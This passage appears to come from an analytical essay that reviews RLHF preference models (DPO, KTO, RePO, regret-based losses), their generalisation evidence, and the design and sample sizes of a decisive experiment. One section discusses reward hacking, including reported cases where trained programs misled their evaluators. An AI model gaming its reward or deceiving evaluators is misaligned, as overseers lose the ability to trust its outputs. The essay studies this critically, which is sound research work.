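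Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. Psychologists often call even 0.2 small, but the effects are growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the effect rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer models were better at predicting people before post-training.

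Overconfidence cannot be the only cause. If post-trained models only underestimated how much people vary, their most probable response would still match the human one as often as before post-training, but Binz and colleagues found that it did not. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, they suggest that post-training replaces human rules of thumb and biases with correct answers.

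The study did not ask models to judge chatbot answers, but applying it to AI judges is a reasonable inference because developers normally use post-trained models as judges, and comparing answers involves both language and reasoning. An AI judge can still agree with people most of the time, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader did. AI judges are riskier for methods that depend on departures from ideal judgement, such as context effects or distorted probabilities, because post-training may remove them.

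Asking a judge to imitate a particular person is unlikely to solve this. When Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details, the models' predictions of that person's responses barely changed. Training on human behaviour was more effective. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, predicted responses better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments it had not seen.

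A developer who needs a human-like judge could therefore train one on some annotators' choices and test it on others'. The test should measure whether the judge makes the same mistakes as people, for instance whether it overrates confident answers as often as they do. This still requires human labels, but far fewer than having people judge everything.

### What to record

For every preference model, a developer should keep the prompt, the answers, their order on the screen, the exact question and instructions, and a code that identifies the annotator without naming her. Labels from AI judges should be marked as such. The other useful records depend on the model:

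| Preference model | What else to record |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | How strongly the annotator prefers the answer, if she says, and several annotators' choices on some of the same pairs |
| Partial return | Complete segments, including pairs in which one ends early |
| Regret | The state in which each segment starts, the model that produced it, its token probabilities, and what annotators believe about how it will continue |
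| Bootstrapped return | What annotators expect to happen next, and some pairs that end in the same state |
| Prospect theory | Single ratings of good or bad, the answers the annotator saw recently, and each answer's probability under the starting model |
| Drift-diffusion | The time of each choice, the length of each answer, and any interruptions |
| Context effects | Every answer on the screen at the time of the choice |
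| Cyclic preferences | Repeated choices by the same annotator between all pairs from a set of at least three answers |

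## Testing whether a faithful objective generalises better

The claim that a preference model closer to human judgement "generalises better" could mean three things. The model might better predict choices it has not seen, including those of other people. A language model trained with it might behave better on new tasks. Training might also reach the same standard with fewer labels.

Each claim can be true without the others. If an annotator overrates confident answers, a model that accurately predicts that annotator may train a worse assistant. A loss can also improve behaviour for reasons unrelated to how people form preferences. A method that learns quickly from a few labels may have no advantage once labels are plentiful.

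The best evidence on prediction comes from small experiments with people. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, for example, regret predicted unseen choices better than partial return did. The RePO paper makes the other two claims for language models, mostly with evidence from mathematics.

### Mathematics without a human judge

Kim and colleagues took questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempted each question eight times, and a program compared its answers with the known ones. The researchers then paired right solutions with wrong ones, which gave about 63,000 preference pairs.

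They trained the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B on these pairs. They tested the trained models on new questions from the same two collections and on two outside tests: AMC23, from an American school competition, and Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MATH, 1.7B | Minerva, 1.7B | MATH, 4B | AMC23, 4B | Minerva, 4B |
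|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 48.50 | 9.60 | 61.20 | 32.50 | 19.90 |
| DPO | 53.44 | 16.91 | 56.66 | 35.00 | 27.21 |
| KTO | 54.42 | 17.28 | 67.38 | 55.00 | 25.74 |
| RePO | 54.50 | 20.59 | 65.54 | 42.50 | 22.43 |
| RePO_det | 54.84 | 25.74 | 65.72 | 47.50 | 23.50 |

At 1.7B, RePO's lead over DPO was larger on Minerva than on MATH, as one would hope from a method that generalises well. At 4B, RePO beat DPO by almost nine points on MATH but scored lower than DPO on Minerva, and KTO beat RePO on all three tests in the table. RePO's lead on MATH was also due in large part to DPO's poor result, as the 4B model scored lower on MATH after DPO training than before it.

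Some of these differences could easily be chance. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies a test of 40 problems. The standard error at RePO's score is about 8 points, and KTO's lead is 12.5 points, or five problems. The Minerva scores fit a test of 272 problems, so RePO trails DPO by 13 problems, which could also be chance.

Kim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, sampling each answer instead of always taking the most probable token. At 4B, KTO then had the highest average on every test except AMC23, where RePO_det led 45.0% to 43.5%. At 1.7B, RePO kept its lead on Minerva, with 20.5% to KTO's 16.4%, but RePO_det fell from 25.7% to 20.0%. The seeds changed only the sampled answers, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

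The comparison was also uneven, because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det. The learning rate they chose for those two was ten times higher than the one they used for every other method. KTO usually works best at a higher learning rate than DPO, which makes its results at 4B more impressive.

The researchers also trained models from other families on the Qwen models' solutions, using RePO_det, which doesn't need the Qwen models' probabilities for those solutions. It raised the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.0% to 62.2% on GSM8K, slightly above KTO's 61.6% and far above DPO's 44.5%. On the Instruct version, which had already been post-trained, RePO_det had the best MATH score but lowered GSM8K from 82.0% to 80.4%. None of the six methods improved the Instruct model on AMC23 or Minerva. In a smaller comparison on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, RePO_det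 matched or beat DPO on most tests, but the researchers left out KTO.

These experiments show that the loss works when one family of models learns from another's solutions. A program supplied every label, so the results can't tell us whether the loss works because it matches human judgement. Kim and colleagues take the gains as a sign that regret is useful beyond human feedback. They may be right, but if so, there is less need for psychology to explain why the loss works.

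RePO's developers ran all of these tests themselves. KTO has had more outside scrutiny, from Li, from Karouzos and colleagues, and from Kim and colleagues, and its results have varied widely. If a frontier laboratory adopted a loss, that would show that the loss is practical, but not that it describes how people form preferences. Outsiders might never learn of the adoption, because companies keep their training methods private.

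### Solutions with the ending cut off

An experiment with incomplete solutions comes closest to testing whether RePO needs less data. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge an unfinished solution less favourably than a finished one, and that regret has this tendency built in. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and labelled the full version as better than the shortened one.

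Adding about 30,000 of these pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score at 1.7B from 72.55% to 77.71%, while RePO stayed near 80%. Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO has to learn from extra data what RePO already assumes. But DPO's starting scores differ from those in their main comparison:

| Test and model | DPO, main comparison | DPO, before adding pairs | DPO, after adding pairs | RePO, before adding pairs |
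|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 77.33 | 72.55 | 77.71 | 80.52 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.44 | 52.14 | 53.52 | 54.50 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 87.87 | 85.22 | 88.63 | 90.60 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.66 | 63.70 | 64.46 | 65.54 |

DPO's scores differ between the two comparisons while RePO's stay the same, and Kim and colleagues don't explain why. Random sampling of answers is an unlikely cause, because when they sampled answers with five seeds, DPO averaged 56.3% on MATH at 4B, close to its score in the main comparison and far from the 63.70% in the other. DPO's two sets of scores probably come from different training runs, perhaps with different settings. If so, a new run changed DPO's GSM8K score at 1.7B by 4.8 points, almost as much as the 5.2 points credited to the extra pairs. Measured from DPO's score in the main comparison, the extra pairs added only 0.4 points.

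Even if DPO's larger gain is real, the shortening of the solutions may not be the reason for it. Adding the shortened solutions gave DPO 50% more data, and probably more updates at a very low learning rate. The experiment needed a control in which DPO received 30,000 more ordinary pairs. RePO had a higher learning rate, so it may have had less left to learn. RePO also gives later tokens more weight, which would encourage a model to finish its solutions regardless of what people think of unfinished ones.

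The experiment also fits poorly with the argument for regret, which is that people imagine how unfinished work will continue. A reader can easily imagine the ending of a correct solution that is missing only its last line. She may still prefer the full version because it contains the answer, but partial return also predicts this preference.

Cho's Manifund proposal claims that a correct model of judgement needs far fewer labels. A direct test would train each method on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 human labels and compare the learning curves. The experiment with shortened solutions changed the kind of data rather than the amount, and it used no human labels.

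### Moving to a new subject

Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on real human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-5-nano compare the model's summaries with ones that people wrote. With DPO, the model won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news articles, a drop of 31.8 points. With GRPO and a reward model, it won 62.6% and 58.8%, a drop of 3.8 points. These results show how hard it is to measure generalisation, because the drops differ greatly even though the win rates on news articles are nearly the same.

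The DPO and GRPO models did almost equally well on news. DPO's score dropped more from Reddit posts to news because it did much better on Reddit posts. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that DPO generalises worse, although Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as over-specialised and GRPO as more robust. A developer who wants to summarise news should compare the scores on news.

KTO's results also depend on the task. In a summarisation run without an imitation stage first, its win rate fell by 38 points between Reddit and news. It did much better in a safety test where the researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on preferences about cybercrime and tested it on requests about violence. The model trained with KTO responded safely 76.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for DPO. KTO had a similar lead on cybercrime (74.5% to 55.2%), so it was better at the task in general but not especially good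 at transferring what it had learned. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that labelling answers individually may have helped, and this kind of labelling doesn't depend on prospect theory.

The subject of the training data had a clearer effect. The researchers paired the original summaries with new ones from a larger model, which they treated as the preferred answers. Training with DPO on pairs about Reddit posts gave a win rate of 62.9% on news, while training on pairs about news articles gave 78.5%. A tenth of the news data worked slightly better than the full set for three other methods, and almost as well for DPO. A developer with a more faithful preference model would have to do better than simply collecting a few examples from the new subject.

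Automatic judges can also hide poor generalisation. Models trained on answers from an engineering forum tended to treat cooking questions as engineering problems, and the judge often rated their answers as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the win rate of a DPO model trained on the engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of one trained on synthetic cooking data rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. People who cook would be better judges of these answers, so a test of human preferences should include them.

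### When better predictions don't train a better model

A developer might expect a preference model to train a better language model if it predicts people's choices more accurately. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this link. Most questions in the benchmark have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model scores a point by ranking the right one first. The researchers also had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and had each of 113 reward models choose the best. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers (a correlation of 0.87).

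Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to results when the reward models were used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO. The model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO had raised it to 60.3. PPO gave similar results to DPO with nearly any decent reward model, although those reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The exceptions were reward models built on a different model family from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but gave much worse results.

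A preference model that raises accuracy from 65% to 67% might therefore make no visible difference after PPO. It might help a developer choose the best of 16 answers, but the correlation of 0.87 comes from reward models of widely varying quality, so it is weak evidence about a difference of two points. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

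Malik and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure correctness rather than agreement with people. For example, they used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and two language models to check facts. If annotators miss errors in confident answers, a model that faithfully predicts their choices would lose points for reproducing their mistakes. To test fidelity, a developer needs a record of what people chose, including when they were wrong.

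Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation for the weak link between accuracy and training results. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy gives the better of two answers with probability $p$, and their rewards differ by $\Delta$. Then

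$$\text{reward variance} = p(1-p)\Delta^2, \qquad \text{slope of the average reward} = p(1-p)\Delta$$

where the slope is how quickly the average reward rises as the log-odds of the better answer increase. If the policy gives each answer half the time and the rewards differ by 0.2, the slope is 0.05. If they differ by 0.02, the ranking is the same but the slope is only 0.005. The slope also depends on the policy. With a difference of 0.2 and a policy that gives the better answer 1% of the time, it is about 0.002.

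Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the general point.

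A more faithful preference model could run into this problem if it correctly predicts that people hardly care which of two answers they get, and so gives both nearly the same score. Multiplying every score by ten would help if all the gaps were too small, but not if the large gaps were between answers that the policy never writes. Researchers who compare preference models by training policies on them should therefore report how much each model's scores vary across the policy's own answers.

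### Does misread feedback lead to reward hacking?

Cho's Manifund proposal also argues that a more faithful preference model would make AI safer. On this view, standard training misinterprets people's choices, so the learned reward diverges from what they want. The model then learns to exploit the difference, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Cho writes that this leads to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks, and that the gap widens with scale.

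It is well established that strong optimisation can exploit a flawed reward. The claim that misreading people causes the flaw is weaker, because a learned reward can be wrong for many other reasons. Annotators may hold false beliefs, the data may leave out important cases, or the network may be too limited. Cho points to proofs that reward-maximising objectives are misspecified. But when Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO can make a policy worse, they assumed that annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so misreading people can't have been the cause.

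A more faithful model can even make reward hacking worse. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests like those their evaluators used, the programs misled the evaluators more often. RePO would not have prevented this, because if a persuasive wrong answer wins a comparison, RePO treats it as the answer with less regret and makes it more probable. To avoid the problem, a preference model would have to separate what annotators want from what they mistakenly believe, as bootstrapped return is meant to do.

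For the last step, Cho cites research linking reward hacking to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. If that link is strong, every cause of reward hacking matters more. But we can't tell from the link how much of the hacking comes from the choice of preference model.

Researchers could test this by training policies on the same labels with different preference models and gradually weakening the KL penalty. At each step, they would compare the learned reward with an independent measure of quality. If Cho is right, policies trained with the standard model should start earning higher rewards for worse work sooner than those trained with the regret model. Researchers could then check whether the policies also differ on unrelated tasks.

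### Designing a decisive experiment

A good test would give every method the same human labels and change only the preference model. The labels should compare unfinished work, because partial return, regret and bootstrapped return make the same predictions for complete answers to one prompt. For example, annotators could compare two AI agents that are halfway through changing a customer's flight. If a program simulates the customer, researchers can later let the agents finish and see the results.

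Some annotators should provide labels only for testing. Some subjects should also be new, such as technical support when the training labels are about travel. The researchers could then test four combinations:

| | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar annotators** | Can the model predict more choices of the same kind? | Does it know how these people judge other things? |
| **New annotators** | Does it describe people in general? | Does it describe how people in general judge other things? |

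The fairest baseline is an ordinary reward model that reads the whole record of each agent's work, since a large network may learn to predict the outcome without being designed to. The regret model would need estimates of what each agent could still achieve, which the researchers could get by finishing the task many times from the same point. They should also give the baseline those estimates as an extra input. Otherwise the regret model might perform better just because it had more information.

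A placebo test would help identify the cause of any gain. The researchers could rerun the regret method with estimates taken from the wrong tasks. If it still did as well, its success would not depend on how people anticipate outcomes. For a method based on prospect theory, the equivalent test would replace the human parameters with ones that don't describe anyone.

The next stage is to train language models with each loss, using the same base model every time. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, give a good reason for this. They used a psychological model of polite speech to measure how language models balance honesty against kindness, for instance when giving a friend an opinion on a bad cake. They trained two base models on two feedback datasets with either DPO or PPO, and the choice of base model seemed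 to affect this balance more than the dataset or the training method did. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole comparison on at least one other base model, in case the best loss depends on the base model.

Matching the regularisation takes some care, because the same coefficient, such as 0.1, can have very different effects in two losses. The researchers could adjust each coefficient until the policies end up at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, or compare them at several distances. Every method should get the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate. The losses should also weight early and late tokens in the same way, unless the difference follows from the theory of judgement. Each loss needs several training runs, because collecting more human judgements can't reveal whether one run was lucky.

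New annotators would then compare the agents' finished work without knowing which loss produced it. They should see the outcome first. A program should check facts such as whether the customer got the right flight. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of training labels would show whether a faithful model needs fewer of them.

If the regret model predicts new annotators' choices better, trains better agents, and loses both advantages in the placebo version, that would be strong evidence that fidelity helps. If the agents improve but the predictions don't, the training loss probably helps for another reason. If only the predictions improve, the model is still useful for studying people, and perhaps for choosing between answers.

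### How many comparisons it would take

Annotators often disagree, so even a perfect preference model can't predict every choice. When Karouzos and colleagues checked their automatic judge, people agreed with one another 69–77% of the time. If every annotator picks the more popular answer 84% of the time, two annotators agree on about 73% of pairs, and no model that treats annotators alike can predict more than 84% of their choices. A difference of two percentage points between preference models could therefore be worth finding.

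Suppose one model predicts 65% of choices correctly and another predicts 67%. If each model gets its own set of test comparisons, the number needed per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.65\times0.35 + 0.67\times0.33\big]}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}800$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. A standard correction for counting whole choices raises the number to about 8,900.

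Testing both models on the same choices takes far fewer comparisons than testing them on separate choices, because only the choices that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can distinguish them. About 2,000 comparisons are enough if these make up 10% of the total, and about 3,900 if they make up 20%. Comparing two trained agents directly would take about 4,900 judgements to detect a 52% preference for one of them.

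These numbers assume that the choices are independent. In practice, a model that predicts one of a person's choices well is likely to predict her others well too. If each annotator makes 90 choices with a correlation of 0.02, the researchers need 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78 times as many choices, or about 24,700 instead of 8,900. With 20 choices from each annotator, they need about 12,300. It is therefore better to recruit more annotators and collect fewer choices from each.

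Cho's minimum budget includes $7,000 for human judgements. If an annotator earns $20 an hour and takes five minutes to compare two agents' work, that would buy at most 4,200 comparisons. This could be enough for a test in which both models predict the same choices, if the choices were nearly independent, but it would leave almost nothing for training labels.
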